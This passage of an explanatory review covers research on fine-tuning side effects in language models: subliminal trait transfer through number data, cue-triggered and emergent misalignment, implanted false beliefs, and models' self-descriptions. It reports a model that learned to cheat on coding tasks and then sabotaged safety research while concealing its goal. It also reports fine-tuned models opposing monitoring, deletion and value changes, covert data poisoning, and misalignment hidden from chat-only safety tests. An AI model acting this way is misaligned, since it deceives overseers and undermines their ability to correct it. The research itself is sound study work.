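A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. There are more tokens than dimensions, so two tokens' lists of numbers can overlap, as features do. When they overlap, anything that moves h towards one token also raises the other's score.

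Suppose the lists for "owl" and "087" have length 1 and an inner product of 0.5, and the list for "eagle" is at right angles to both. Telling the teacher to love owls moves h by 4 units along the list for "owl", whatever the question. This raises the score of "owl" by 4 and that of "087" by 4 × 0.5 = 2, so "087" appears about 220 times in 30,000 numbers, instead of 30 times. A student that learns to match this frequency moves its own h by 2 units along the list for "087", which raises the score of "owl" by 2 × 0.5 = 1 and leaves the score of "eagle" unchanged.

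| Invented example | Original model | Teacher told to love owls | Student trained on the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "087" as the next number | 0.10% | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| "owl" as favourite animal | 1.0% | 36% | 2.7% |
| "eagle" as favourite animal | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The student has become more than twice as likely to name the owl, though it has only learned about numbers.

Zur and colleagues looked for such pairs in a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. They told it to like owls and noted which numbers became more probable. Then they reversed the test, without fine-tuning the model, and told it that it loved the number 087. The probability of "owl" rose from 1%, making it one of the model's five most likely answers. When they told the model that it loved 23, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. The linked numbers were also more common in the datasets that Cloud's teachers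 produced for the corresponding animals.

These results show a link between numbers and animals, but they don't show that overlapping output lists cause it. A commenter pointed out that the team hadn't measured the overlap between "owl" and "087". Another noted that random lists of several thousand numbers are nearly at right angles to each other, so having more tokens than dimensions doesn't have to produce much overlap.

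A bigger problem for this view is that most of the effect disappeared when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers in the original study, within or across answers. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears overall, so if "087" passed on the liking just by being common, the shuffled data should have worked about as well. Zur's attempt at prevention also suggests that the explanation is partial, since keeping the teacher from choosing improbable numbers only reduced the success rate from 60% to about 28%.

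A later paper, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), gives entanglement a smaller role, calling it "non-dominant" in the usual number-sequence setting. The paper does show that entanglement can pass on a preference. Students learned a teacher's favourite number even though the experimenters had hidden that number during training, and gave it a probability of 1.7%, about 110 times its starting value. Removing the overlap between the number's output list and those of similar tokens cut this probability to zero, while removing a random overlap had no effect. Most of the similar tokens were also numbers, so their link to the favourite number is less surprising than a link between a number and an owl.

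Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to divergence tokens, their name for the few places where teachers with different favourites would choose different next numbers. Training only on these tokens preserved the transfer, and leaving them out weakened or removed it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared the log-probabilities of each sequence's tokens under owl-loving and neutral instructions. On average, just five tokens per sequence accounted for 67% of the total difference. This helps explain why shuffling weakens the transfer so much, since a number may carry the signal only in a particular position.

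### Many weak correlations

A more general account, log-linearity, doesn't depend on particular pairs of tokens. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from the hypothesis that

log p(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r),

where s is a system prompt, p a user's prompt and r a response. The list φ(s) represents what the system prompt does to the model, and ψ(p, r) represents the prompt and response. Each has about 10,000 numbers. If v is the difference between φ for "You really love owls" and φ for no system prompt, the instruction changes the log-probability of every response by about v · ψ(p, r).

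A teacher's number lists tend to have a slightly positive v · ψ because the teacher wrote them under the owl instruction. Training on them moves the student's φ in the direction of v. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, say the student then behaves as if it had received the instruction.

Tiny correlations can add up to a large one. Suppose each example is a vector of length 1 with a component of 0.02 towards owls, and the rest is random. After 100 examples, the owl components add up to 2 and the random parts, which mostly cancel, add up to about 10. After 10,000 examples, the owl total is 200 and the random total is about 100, so the sum points mainly towards owls. In real data the rest isn't random. Aden-Ali and colleagues note that the examples in an ordinary fine-tuning set often share some other direction, which can outweigh a small component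 like this one.

They therefore tested the idea on preference data, which are more varied. They scored each pair of answers by how much an instruction increased the teacher's preference for the chosen answer, then trained students on the highest-scoring pairs. One student learned to answer in Spanish from data that contained no Spanish. Pairs selected using other instructions gave students a liking for an animal or the persona of an evil ruler.

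These effects also pass between unrelated models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used an OLMo model to select the data and trained five students: the same model, a newer OLMo model and three from other model families. So hidden effects don't generally require a shared origin, though those in the number experiments do. Quirks of one network's weights can't fully explain the effects if the same data also affect Llama and Qwen models.

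Although log-linearity describes only probabilities, it fits the word-association reading badly. It treats the student's default behaviour as a single point, the value of φ with no system prompt, and moving that point can change the answers to every question. This is very close to the idea that one state affects the answers to many questions. However, φ is a mathematical summary of what a model outputs, and the hypothesis doesn't specify where in the network it is, if anywhere. With 10,000 dimensions, φ can also change in many ways that affect only a few answers.

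### A liking that depends on a system prompt

Nief and colleagues found that a preference a model picks up from training on numbers can be fragile. They fine-tuned Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, using one of three system prompts. The prompt named the model as Qwen, named it as ChatGPT, or was empty. The table shows how often students trained with rank-32 adapters mentioned wolves in their answers.

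| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with empty prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

A student model that nearly always chose the wolf when the system prompt called it ChatGPT almost never did when the prompt called it Qwen. The unmatched results within each column are similar, so they probably show roughly what each prompt produces without any preference for wolves. Most of the effect on cat and eagle preferences remained when the researchers switched on the learned adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, but little remained when they switched it on everywhere except that word. Most people would hesitate to call something a preference if changing one name in the instructions removes it.

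*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* refutes their further conclusion that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. They had based it on the effect peaking at middling ranks and vanishing when they trained all the weights. The paper attributes this pattern to their use of a single learning rate for all ranks and to too little data for the larger adapters. With a suitable learning rate and up to a million examples, the effect appeared at every rank and with full-weight training. These experiments didn't vary the system prompt, so they don't contradict the finding about context.

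In the same experiments, the students put owls into short stories without being asked about animals. This shows that the effect isn't tied to one question, but a general boost to the probability of the word "owl" would also produce these stories. It would be stronger evidence against this view if the student chose the owl when the answer didn't contain that word, for example in a German conversation or from a description of a bird that hunts mice at night.

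Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a model's favourite animal without using a teacher model. They generated lists of uniformly random numbers and estimated how much training on each number would push the model towards naming a particular animal, such as the elephant. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists while ignoring the numbers that pushed the wrong way. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs that followed the same recipe with a different seed. This is strong evidence that some side effects are accidents, although the researchers had to search for these accidents and combine them deliberately.

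The best-known side effects don't look like accidents of this kind. The same insecure code misaligns both GPT and Qwen models, so its effect doesn't depend on a shared origin. Arbitrary links between tokens also wouldn't explain why the code does little harm when the user has asked for it, or why claiming to run on a toaster has little effect on a model's preferences. Subliminal learning shows that a meaningless association can change an answer, but not that most changed answers arise this way.

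### Opinions the model already had

There is a position between a new set of preferences and a mere change of words. Perhaps GPT-4.1 already had opinions about how people should treat a conscious AI, and fine-tuning only taught it that it was one. A commenter on the announcement of the consciousness study, who had first posted the argument on Twitter, set it out in roughly these steps:

1. The model has views about what is good or bad for a conscious AI.
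2. Fine-tuning teaches it that it is a conscious AI.
3. It applies those views to itself.

To test this, the commenter asked GPT-4.1, without fine-tuning, to imagine a new type of AI that would certainly be conscious. It rated 20 ways of treating or designing this AI from −5 (bad) to 5 (good). The ratings correlated at 0.77 with the fine-tuned model's shifts.

| Treatment of a conscious AI | Rating by the original GPT-4.1 | The fine-tuned GPT-4.1, about itself |
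|---|---|---|
| Moral consideration | +5 | Claimed to deserve it |
| Greater autonomy | +4 | Wanted more independence |
| Memory between conversations | +3 | Asked for it |
| A physical body | +2 | No clear change |
| Red-teaming | 0 | No clear change |
| Monitoring of its written reasoning | −2 | Disliked it |
| Permanent deletion of its weights | −4 | Opposed it |
| Changing its values or persona without its input | −5 | Opposed changes to its persona |

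The agreement is striking, especially on red-teaming, where one might have expected a conscious AI to object. But it comes from one answer to one prompt, in what the commenter called a low-effort experiment. With only 20 questions, a standard 95% interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.50 to 0.90, and that doesn't account for how much the ratings might change if GPT-4.1 answered again. The correlation also leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained.

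There was also no control. GPT-4.1 may rate autonomy as good and deception as bad for almost anyone. Asking it the same questions about an AI that is certainly not conscious would show whether consciousness affects the ratings. If those ratings predicted the fine-tuned model's shifts just as well, the second step of the argument would not be needed to explain the shifts.

Chua, one of the study's authors, agreed that most of the preferences were unsurprising. He said "new preferences" meant only preferences that the original GPT-4.1 had not expressed, and that it was reasonable to say they came from pre-training. But he pointed out that Claude Opus 4.0 and DeepSeek talk less about wanting autonomy than the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 does. Pre-training text also contains many conscious AIs that are hostile to humans, and Chua said he didn't know why GPT-4.1 became a friendly one.

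The commenter replied that models also give different answers when asked how a conscious AI should be treated, and that Claude had given somewhat different ratings. On this account, the fine-tuned model is still ChatGPT, with its usual values and one new belief about itself, rather than a new persona. This would explain why the model stayed friendly, and why the toaster claim had so little effect, since few people have strong views about how toasters should be treated.

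If this view is right, each model's ratings before fine-tuning should predict its own shifts better than another model's ratings do, which would be easy to check. For example, DeepSeek's weak response on autonomy should go with a lower rating for autonomy in a conscious AI.

If the commenter is right, the sceptical conclusion is partly true, because the model's general values haven't changed. But the commenter's explanation also assumes that the model has general values, and that one changed belief about itself affects its answers on shutdown, memory and privacy. A sceptic who accepts this explanation can't also hold that only word associations have changed.

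### Role-play or belief

Sceptics can instead say that the model is playing a character. Fiction and online discussion describe many conscious AIs that value their freedom and fear being switched off, and a model that has learned to say "I am conscious" may just be imitating them. Josh Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, told Scientific American that a conversation with Claude is between a human character and an assistant character, and that "the simulator writes the assistant character". He doubts that any conversation could settle whether the model is conscious.

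Another commenter on the consciousness study leaned towards this reading because an instruction to act as a conscious AI has much the same effect as the fine-tuning, the models remain cooperative, and their actions change less than their words. These facts fit role-play well, but they also fit a weak preference that is usually outweighed by a stronger preference for being helpful.

If the ordinary assistant is also a character, as the persona view holds, then calling the new answers role-play tells us little, because GPT-4.1's original denial that it was conscious was also part of a role. An actor playing a doctor will say "I'm a doctor" on stage but won't treat someone who faints in the audience. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the model relies on its new claim outside conversations about that claim.

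One way to find out is to test whether a model will give something up to act on a preference. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they chose when navigating a virtual environment and picking conversation topics. They also varied the penalties and rewards attached to the choices, and checked whether answers to a well-being questionnaire stayed the same when they reworded the prompts. Applied to the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, this method could show whether the model would give up a reward to keep its reasoning private. A model playing its part thoroughly might also give up the reward, so the result would be most informative if the model kept it.

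Evidence from a model's activations could help answer questions that its words alone can't. *The state of AI consciousness research* describes an experiment in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted a concept directly into a model's activations. The model reported an "injected thought" before it had written anything about the concept, so the report can't have been based on its own text. At least some of a model's statements about itself therefore depend on its internal state. This may not be true of a trained-in claim to be conscious, since the training produces that claim whatever the internal state.

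Chua suggested running the consciousness experiment in reverse, by training a model to value the privacy of its reasoning and seeing whether it then claims to be conscious. If the two ideas are linked only because their words tend to appear together, the effect should be similar in both directions. If the model reasons from a belief about itself, the effect could run mostly from consciousness to privacy, because being conscious is a reason to want privacy, but a model could also want privacy for other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. A strong effect in both directions would be harder to interpret, because a model might also infer from its wish for privacy that it is the kind of AI that is conscious.

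## Whether the changed answers hold across wordings, formats and actions

If fine-tuning has given a model a new character, the change should appear in free text, in multiple-choice answers and in what the model does with tools. If fine-tuning has only linked certain words, the change should disappear when a question uses other words or calls for another kind of answer. If the change spreads by similarity, it should fade gradually as prompts get further from the training data in subject, task or format, as it did when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code. If broad changes are easier to learn than narrow ones, the change should hold widely unless some of the training data contradict it. If fine-tuning has damaged the model, its answers should be worse or less consistent everywhere, and a harmless cue shouldn't be able to switch the damage on and off.

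### From multiple choice to free text

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to match how Americans split on multiple-choice survey questions. Training on one topic, such as politics or religion, brought its answers on the other topics closer to the public's in all but one combination of topics. Training on questions about COVID or politics had an especially large effect on answers about trust in institutions.

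Part of this shift may come from the model becoming less certain, rather than from a change in its opinions. Jo measured the average distance between the model's answers and the public's, which was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on new questions after training on all topics. Spreading the starting model's probabilities more evenly, without changing which answers it preferred, reduced the distance to 0.17. A model that learned from one topic to be less certain would therefore move towards the public on every topic. That wouldn't explain why some pairs of topics are more closely linked than others.

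Jo saw no difference between the free-text answers of the starting model and those of the model trained on all topics. This fits the idea that training changed how the model picks a lettered option, not what it says about politics. The trained model's accuracy on a general knowledge test, which also asks for letters, fell on almost all the subjects shown. But the free-text check was limited, because Jo read only 100 answers to each of eight questions, and only two of the questions, on the death penalty and universal healthcare, were about politics. A better check would be to give the model the survey questions without the options and have a judge model sort the answers.

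Jo also trained the model on short written answers from the game show *Family Feud*, and this time the form of those answers carried over to the model's free text. Its answers became shorter, about a third of its stories broke off early, and its jokes lacked punchlines.

### Misalignment behind a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Most were normal, but every recipe for fish or seafood contained something poisonous that the assistant didn't mention. They then asked the models the usual eight questions about subjects such as boredom and money, along with versions that mentioned the sea. In his interview with Qureshi (2026), Evans says the model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, such as freelancing, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the user asked about the maritime industry.

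GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only when a question mentioned fish or the sea, at least when no more than a fifth of the recipes were poisonous. The appendix to *Conditional misalignment* shows that GPT-4.1 also gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions, even when only a tenth of the recipes were poisonous, though fewer than to questions about the sea.

The team found the same pattern after mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Here the cue was a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string.

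| Model and training data | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous recipes (question about boredom) | Fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous recipes (question about money) | Maritime industry | 0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Python string | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
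| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Python string | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Python string | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Request for teaching material | near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row shows that GPT-4.1, after training on insecure code that the user had asked for, misbehaves when a question has the same educational framing as the training data. GPT-4o rarely does (0.3%). Models trained on such code are one of the best-known controls in this field, and they had previously seemed well behaved.

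GPT-4o gives misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary questions when it is fine-tuned only on insecure code. Replacing a tenth of the data with ordinary conversations brings that close to zero. This is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning produces a broad change only when none of the data contradict it. In Soligo and Turner's experiments with bad medical advice, however, the misalignment stayed broad even when five sixths of the data were good advice on other subjects. This may be because medical advice is harder to distinguish from other advice than code is from conversation, so the model had more trouble learning to limit its bad answers to medicine.

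These results count against damage to the model as the main explanation. The GPT-4o model trained on poisonous recipes was as accurate as the starting model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It is also hard to see how damage would affect answers to a prompt about a fishing trip but not one about a road trip.

The word-association view is a better explanation for only some of the experiments. The phrase "maritime industry" is unlikely to occur in a recipe for baked cod, so the model must be responding to a connection in meaning. Shared words seem to matter more in another experiment, in which Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the facts from Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training prompt.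 They also did so fairly often when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. The results varied a lot between training runs. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so about 90% of the time.

When a cue works, the model's answers include harmful advice, extreme views and deception on subjects unrelated to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues therefore use the term "conditional personas". The persona view is consistent with this if the model infers a character separately for each context, but it then loses its simplest prediction, that a new character will appear everywhere.

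### Removing the cue's effect

If the misalignment depends on a cue because of what the training data contain, different data should break the link. *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad security, legal or medical advice. Adding ordinary requests with good answers to the training data reduced misalignment on the usual questions from 34–38% to 2–6%. But the misalignment often returned when the user first mentioned a situation from the trained subject, such as a legal problem, and then asked about something else.

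Mai and Kaczér argue that the model had learned a spurious correlation. In training, legal situations were always followed by bad answers, so the model responded to the situation and not to the request. They then added sentences describing a user's situation, taken from the training data, to some of the ordinary requests and left the good answers unchanged. In a second version, they took the sentences from everyday conversations instead.

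| Misaligned answers after a mention of the trained subject | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| With ordinary requests and good answers | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Same, some with everyday situations | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Same, some with situations from the training data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The model still gave bad advice on the trained subject at least 92% of the time, so the extra sentences had not simply undone the training. The figure in the first row is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers left out the roughly 40% of answers that were incoherent.

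The similarity view predicts the last row, since training on good answers to prompts like the test prompts should correct the answers to those prompts. Similarity in subject matter alone would not have predicted the row above it, where training on everyday situations removed most of the effect even though they have little to do with law or medicine. Perhaps that training taught the model to attend to the request and ignore what comes before it.

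### Clean data that strengthen a trait

Good data can also have the opposite effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a model learns almost nothing from a set of unusual examples until harmless examples of the same kind are added. In one experiment, the unusual examples were requests from a user called Michael, answered with the outdated bird names that can give a model a 19th-century persona. Qwen3-8B trained on these alone showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding modern bird names requested by other users raised this to 71.9%, while answers to other users rarely showed the persona.

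Their explanation treats the trait as a sum of two contributions:

strength of trait = a × (bird-name task present) + b × (Michael present).

The task and the name always appear together in the unusual examples, so these examples determine only the sum of a and b. Training favours small changes to the weights. The task takes up much more of the text than the name, so attaching the trait to the task requires a smaller change, and a ends up large and b small. An ordinary question from Michael contains the name but not the task, so the trait hardly shows. The examples with modern bird names contain the task without the trait, so training on them pushes a towards zero. Only b can then account for the unusual examples, and Michael's name alone is enough to bring out the persona.

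Soligo and colleagues use the same preference for small weight changes to explain broad misalignment, but here it leads to a change that depends on a cue. On this account, whether a change is broad or conditional would depend largely on which explanations the rest of the data rule out. Clarke and colleagues call the account a simplified hypothesis. It doesn't explain why a large enough set of unusual examples sometimes passes on the trait without any clean data, or why the effect depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

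Misalignment can behave in the same way. Training only on examples of cheating under an inoculation prompt had little effect, with 6.7% of answers misaligned under that prompt. Adding harmless examples under a normal prompt raised the figure to 15.7%. The persona view doesn't predict this increase, because the harmless examples are evidence of a good assistant. Clarke and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using a white patch in the corner of the image in place of the name, which shows that a cue can come to control a trait even in a network that has no characters.

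### From cheating to sabotage

The tests described so far looked at what models write in a conversation. The consciousness-claiming models expressed new preferences but kept helping with tasks that went against those preferences. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and became broadly misaligned. Evans told Qureshi that when the researchers ran it as a coding agent on a real codebase, to help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. He thought the attempt was fairly competent and wouldn't expect one like it from weaker models, because they can't help much with coding. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes planned to hide that its real goal was reward, then told the user that it aimed to be helpful and harmless.

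This sabotage is the best evidence that a side effect can extend to a model's actions. It is hard to explain as a link between words, because the model has to work out which change to the code would do harm. The persona view explains it easily, since someone who cheats and lies about it might also obstruct the people trying to catch them.

The similarity view can also explain the sabotage, since the model learned to cheat while writing code and the sabotage took place in code too. Safety research often involves building checks on what a model does, so undermining it may resemble getting round the tests in a coding task. If the model sabotaged safety research more often than other code with similar checks, that would support the view that it has taken on a character with its own reasons for acting.

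The effects of further training also suggest that similarity between training and test prompts matters. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers gave such models safety training on prompts resembling ordinary chats. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model acted as an agent, so a tester who looked only at conversations would have missed it.

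### How firmly models hold trained-in facts

A model's false facts are easier to check than its opinions, because opinions have no agreed answer to compare them with. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that presented a false claim as true, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tested whether the model used the claim in other tasks, whether it abandoned the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represented the claim as true.

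The trained models applied their false facts in tasks that the documents did not contain. They used the wrong temperature in code for a smart oven and in estimates of a bakery's maintenance costs. A false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The change had therefore spread to new formats and to consequences several steps from the false facts.

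A well-written system prompt produced similar results in these tasks. The researchers also challenged the claim by telling the models to answer from first principles because their training might have taught them something false, and by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the trained models mostly maintained it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference.

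In the consciousness experiment, telling GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious shifted its preferences more than fine-tuning did, but the size of a shift doesn't show how stable it is. Arguing with the prompted and fine-tuned versions for several turns would show whether the fine-tuned version's preferences last longer.

The least plausible facts were also the least stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text. This roughly matches the word-association view, which predicts that answers depend on how a question is asked. For plausible facts, the evidence favours a single change that underlies many answers.

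The results from activations are harder to interpret. A standard probe for truth classified most of the trained-in claims as true, but it did the same for prompted claims, which the models soon abandoned. A stricter probe, trained to tell true claims from implanted false ones, identified most of the false ones. It missed all the invented events dated after the end of the model's training data, and three of the five plausible ones dated before it. Slocum and colleagues point out that the model may believe even the claims this probe identifies as false, because the probe could be detecting some quirk of the invented documents.

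Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the same effect without retraining a model for every fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document's fact was stated in a tag in the prompt, and after training they put new facts in the tag. An answer counted only if the model used the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of answers that counted rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. When challenged, the model still gave up these facts more readily than models trained on a single fact gave up theirs.

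Fine-tuning that gives a model a firm new belief may also damage its other abilities. The models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from fictional or invented ones, which the researchers tested with names such as Hogwarts. The model trained with tags kept most of this ability. So evidence that a model holds a new fact firmly and uses it sensibly doesn't rule out damage elsewhere.

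### Models that describe their own training

If fine-tuning gives a model a new character, the model should also describe itself differently. In January 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models can describe a habit they learned in training even though no training example describes it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on insecure code that states, "The code I write is insecure".

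Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether a model's descriptions of itself change when its behaviour does. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then trained them again on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers were and asked the models to rate themselves in four ways. In one, the models gave a number. In another, they answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait.

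| Average score (0–1, higher is worse) | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, including the starting ones, harmfulness and self-rating had a rank correlation of 0.79. This is awkward for the word-association view, because wrong trivia answers don't mention harm or misalignment. But the models trained on trivia recovered much more in their self-ratings than in their answers. Anyone relying on what they said about themselves would have overestimated how well the retraining had worked. (The harmfulness scores use the worst of ten answers to each question, so they are higher than a typical user would see.)

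*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* found a clearer mismatch between how models behave and how they describe themselves. The study fine-tuned a Qwen model on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. The models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice always chose the aligned one, even though the legal and security models were among the most harmful of the six. In a test of whether models could recognise their own answers, the insecure-code model recognised 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its harmful ones.

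Half of these models therefore lack the consistent character that the simplest persona view predicts. A defender of that view could say that they play a villain who pretends to be good, or one who sincerely believes he is good, but almost any character would fit their answers too. One research group made all three datasets that led models to call themselves misaligned, and other groups made the rest, so the way the examples are written may matter more than their subject.

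Some of the link between a model's behaviour and its self-description may not require self-knowledge. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a rank-1 LoRA adapter is enough for a model to describe its trained behaviour, and that a single steering vector can reproduce the effect. If that vector represents risk, for example, it could make a model both choose risky options and call itself "risky" without examining itself. One internal state would then affect many answers, which counts against explaining them by separate word associations. The vectors also differed between domains, so they don't look like a general capacity for self-knowledge.

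Ordinary models' descriptions of themselves seem to contain little that is specific to the model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" were just as accurate, and other models' self-predictions matched a model's behaviour at least as well as its own did. Wording the predictions in the first person made them more flattering. A fine-tuned model's description of itself as aligned may therefore just repeat typical AI assistant text.

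Some evidence suggests that a model's self-description affects its behaviour as well as reflecting it. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on a misaligned model's reports about itself can pass on as much misalignment as training on the original harmful data. Training that disrupted a model's ability to recognise its own answers made misalignment worse, while mixing self-reports into the training data defended against it. The persona view can explain these results, since learning what sort of assistant it is should change how a model acts. But a misaligned model's self-reports also contain harmful content, so the similarity view could also explain why training on them passes on misalignment.

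### An experiment to separate the views

Most of these results fit more than one view because the cue, the format and the subject change together. Researchers could separate these by testing the model fine-tuned on the poisonous recipes. Some questions would concern the sea but share no words with the recipes, such as a question in another language about work in a harbour. Others would share words with the recipes but not their subject, such as one about a friend who is "fishing for compliments". Each question would come in three forms, which would require a written answer, a choice between two options, or an action with tools, such as managing bookings for a ferry company. Before fine-tuning, the researchers would measure how far each prompt's activations lie from those of the recipes.

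| View | Sea in meaning only | Shared words only | Written answers, choices and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New character in sea-related contexts | Harmful | Normal | Harmful in all three, whatever the distance |
| Spread by similarity | Harmful if activations are close | Harmful if activations are close | Less harmful as distance grows |
| Word association | Normal | Harmful | Mostly in written answers |
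| Damage | Worse, but no more harmful than elsewhere | Same | Worse in all three |

The view that broad changes are easier to learn makes nearly the same predictions here as the persona view, because it concerns how training produces a change more than what the change is. Asking the model to describe itself, with and without a mention of the sea, would help to tell the two views apart, because a model that has taken on a character should describe itself accordingly, while one that has learned a tendency to do harm only because it was easy to learn might not.

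The experiment would need many samples because GPT-4o's rates on the individual sea-related questions reported above were below 9%. Reliably telling a rate of 4% from one of 8% takes about 550 answers in each condition.

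## Whether side effects can be foreseen

With a good explanation of side effects, researchers should be able to predict, before they train a model, what will change, in which direction and by how much. They can now estimate the size of some side effects fairly well if they have already measured the same effect in other models. They have been much worse at predicting new kinds of side effect.

### The survey before the insecure-code paper

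Before publishing the insecure-code result, Betley and colleagues gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The surveyed researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility towards humans, according to the announcement quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* adds that the team pre-registered the survey, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting any answers.

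Hiding the real results in a list was a good idea, because people easily convince themselves they would have expected a result they already know. After publication, some people on Twitter called the finding obvious. One argued that you should expect broader misalignment if you train a model to undermine people in one area. Evans replied by citing the survey. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary that collects these reactions, concludes that most of these people misdescribed what they had thought beforehand.

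The survey, which Evans described to 80,000 Hours as "a little survey", supports only a modest conclusion. A rating of surprise isn't a probability, and someone could have expected harmful advice but not praise for Hitler. The survey also measured researchers' intuitions, not what each theory implies. Versions of the persona view had existed since 2022, and the result follows fairly naturally from them, but Evans knew of no theory or argument that had predicted it. In a better survey, supporters of each view would give probabilities before anyone trains the model.

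### A straight line between subjects

The size of a known side effect follows a surprisingly regular pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five assistants with 7 to 14 billion parameters (two Qwen models, a Llama, an OLMo and a Falcon Mamba) to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on other subjects, such as cooking, cybersecurity and home repairs. They did the same for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They varied settings such as the learning rate to produce models that showed each trait to very different degrees.

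The rates in two subjects are easier to compare after a probit transform. This replaces a percentage with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. In these units, the results lay close to a straight line:

probit(rate in untrained subject) ≈ α + β × probit(rate in trained subject).

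Each pair of subjects has its own α and β, but all five models share roughly the same line.

Suppose that for medicine and home repairs α is −0.8 and β is 0.6 (invented values), and that a newly trained model gives unsafe advice on 90% of medical questions. The probit of 90% is 1.28. Multiplying by 0.6 and subtracting 0.8 gives −0.03, which converts back to 49%. We can therefore predict, without asking the model any questions about home repairs, that it would give unsafe advice on about half of them.

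The line accounted for at least 90% of the variation (an R² of 0.9 or more) for all 14 pairs of subjects in the main results. These fits used data from every model. In a harder test, which fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. In seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line predicted the results less accurately than the fifth model's own average would have. OLMo was an exception for some subjects. For example, its slope from sports to medicine was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

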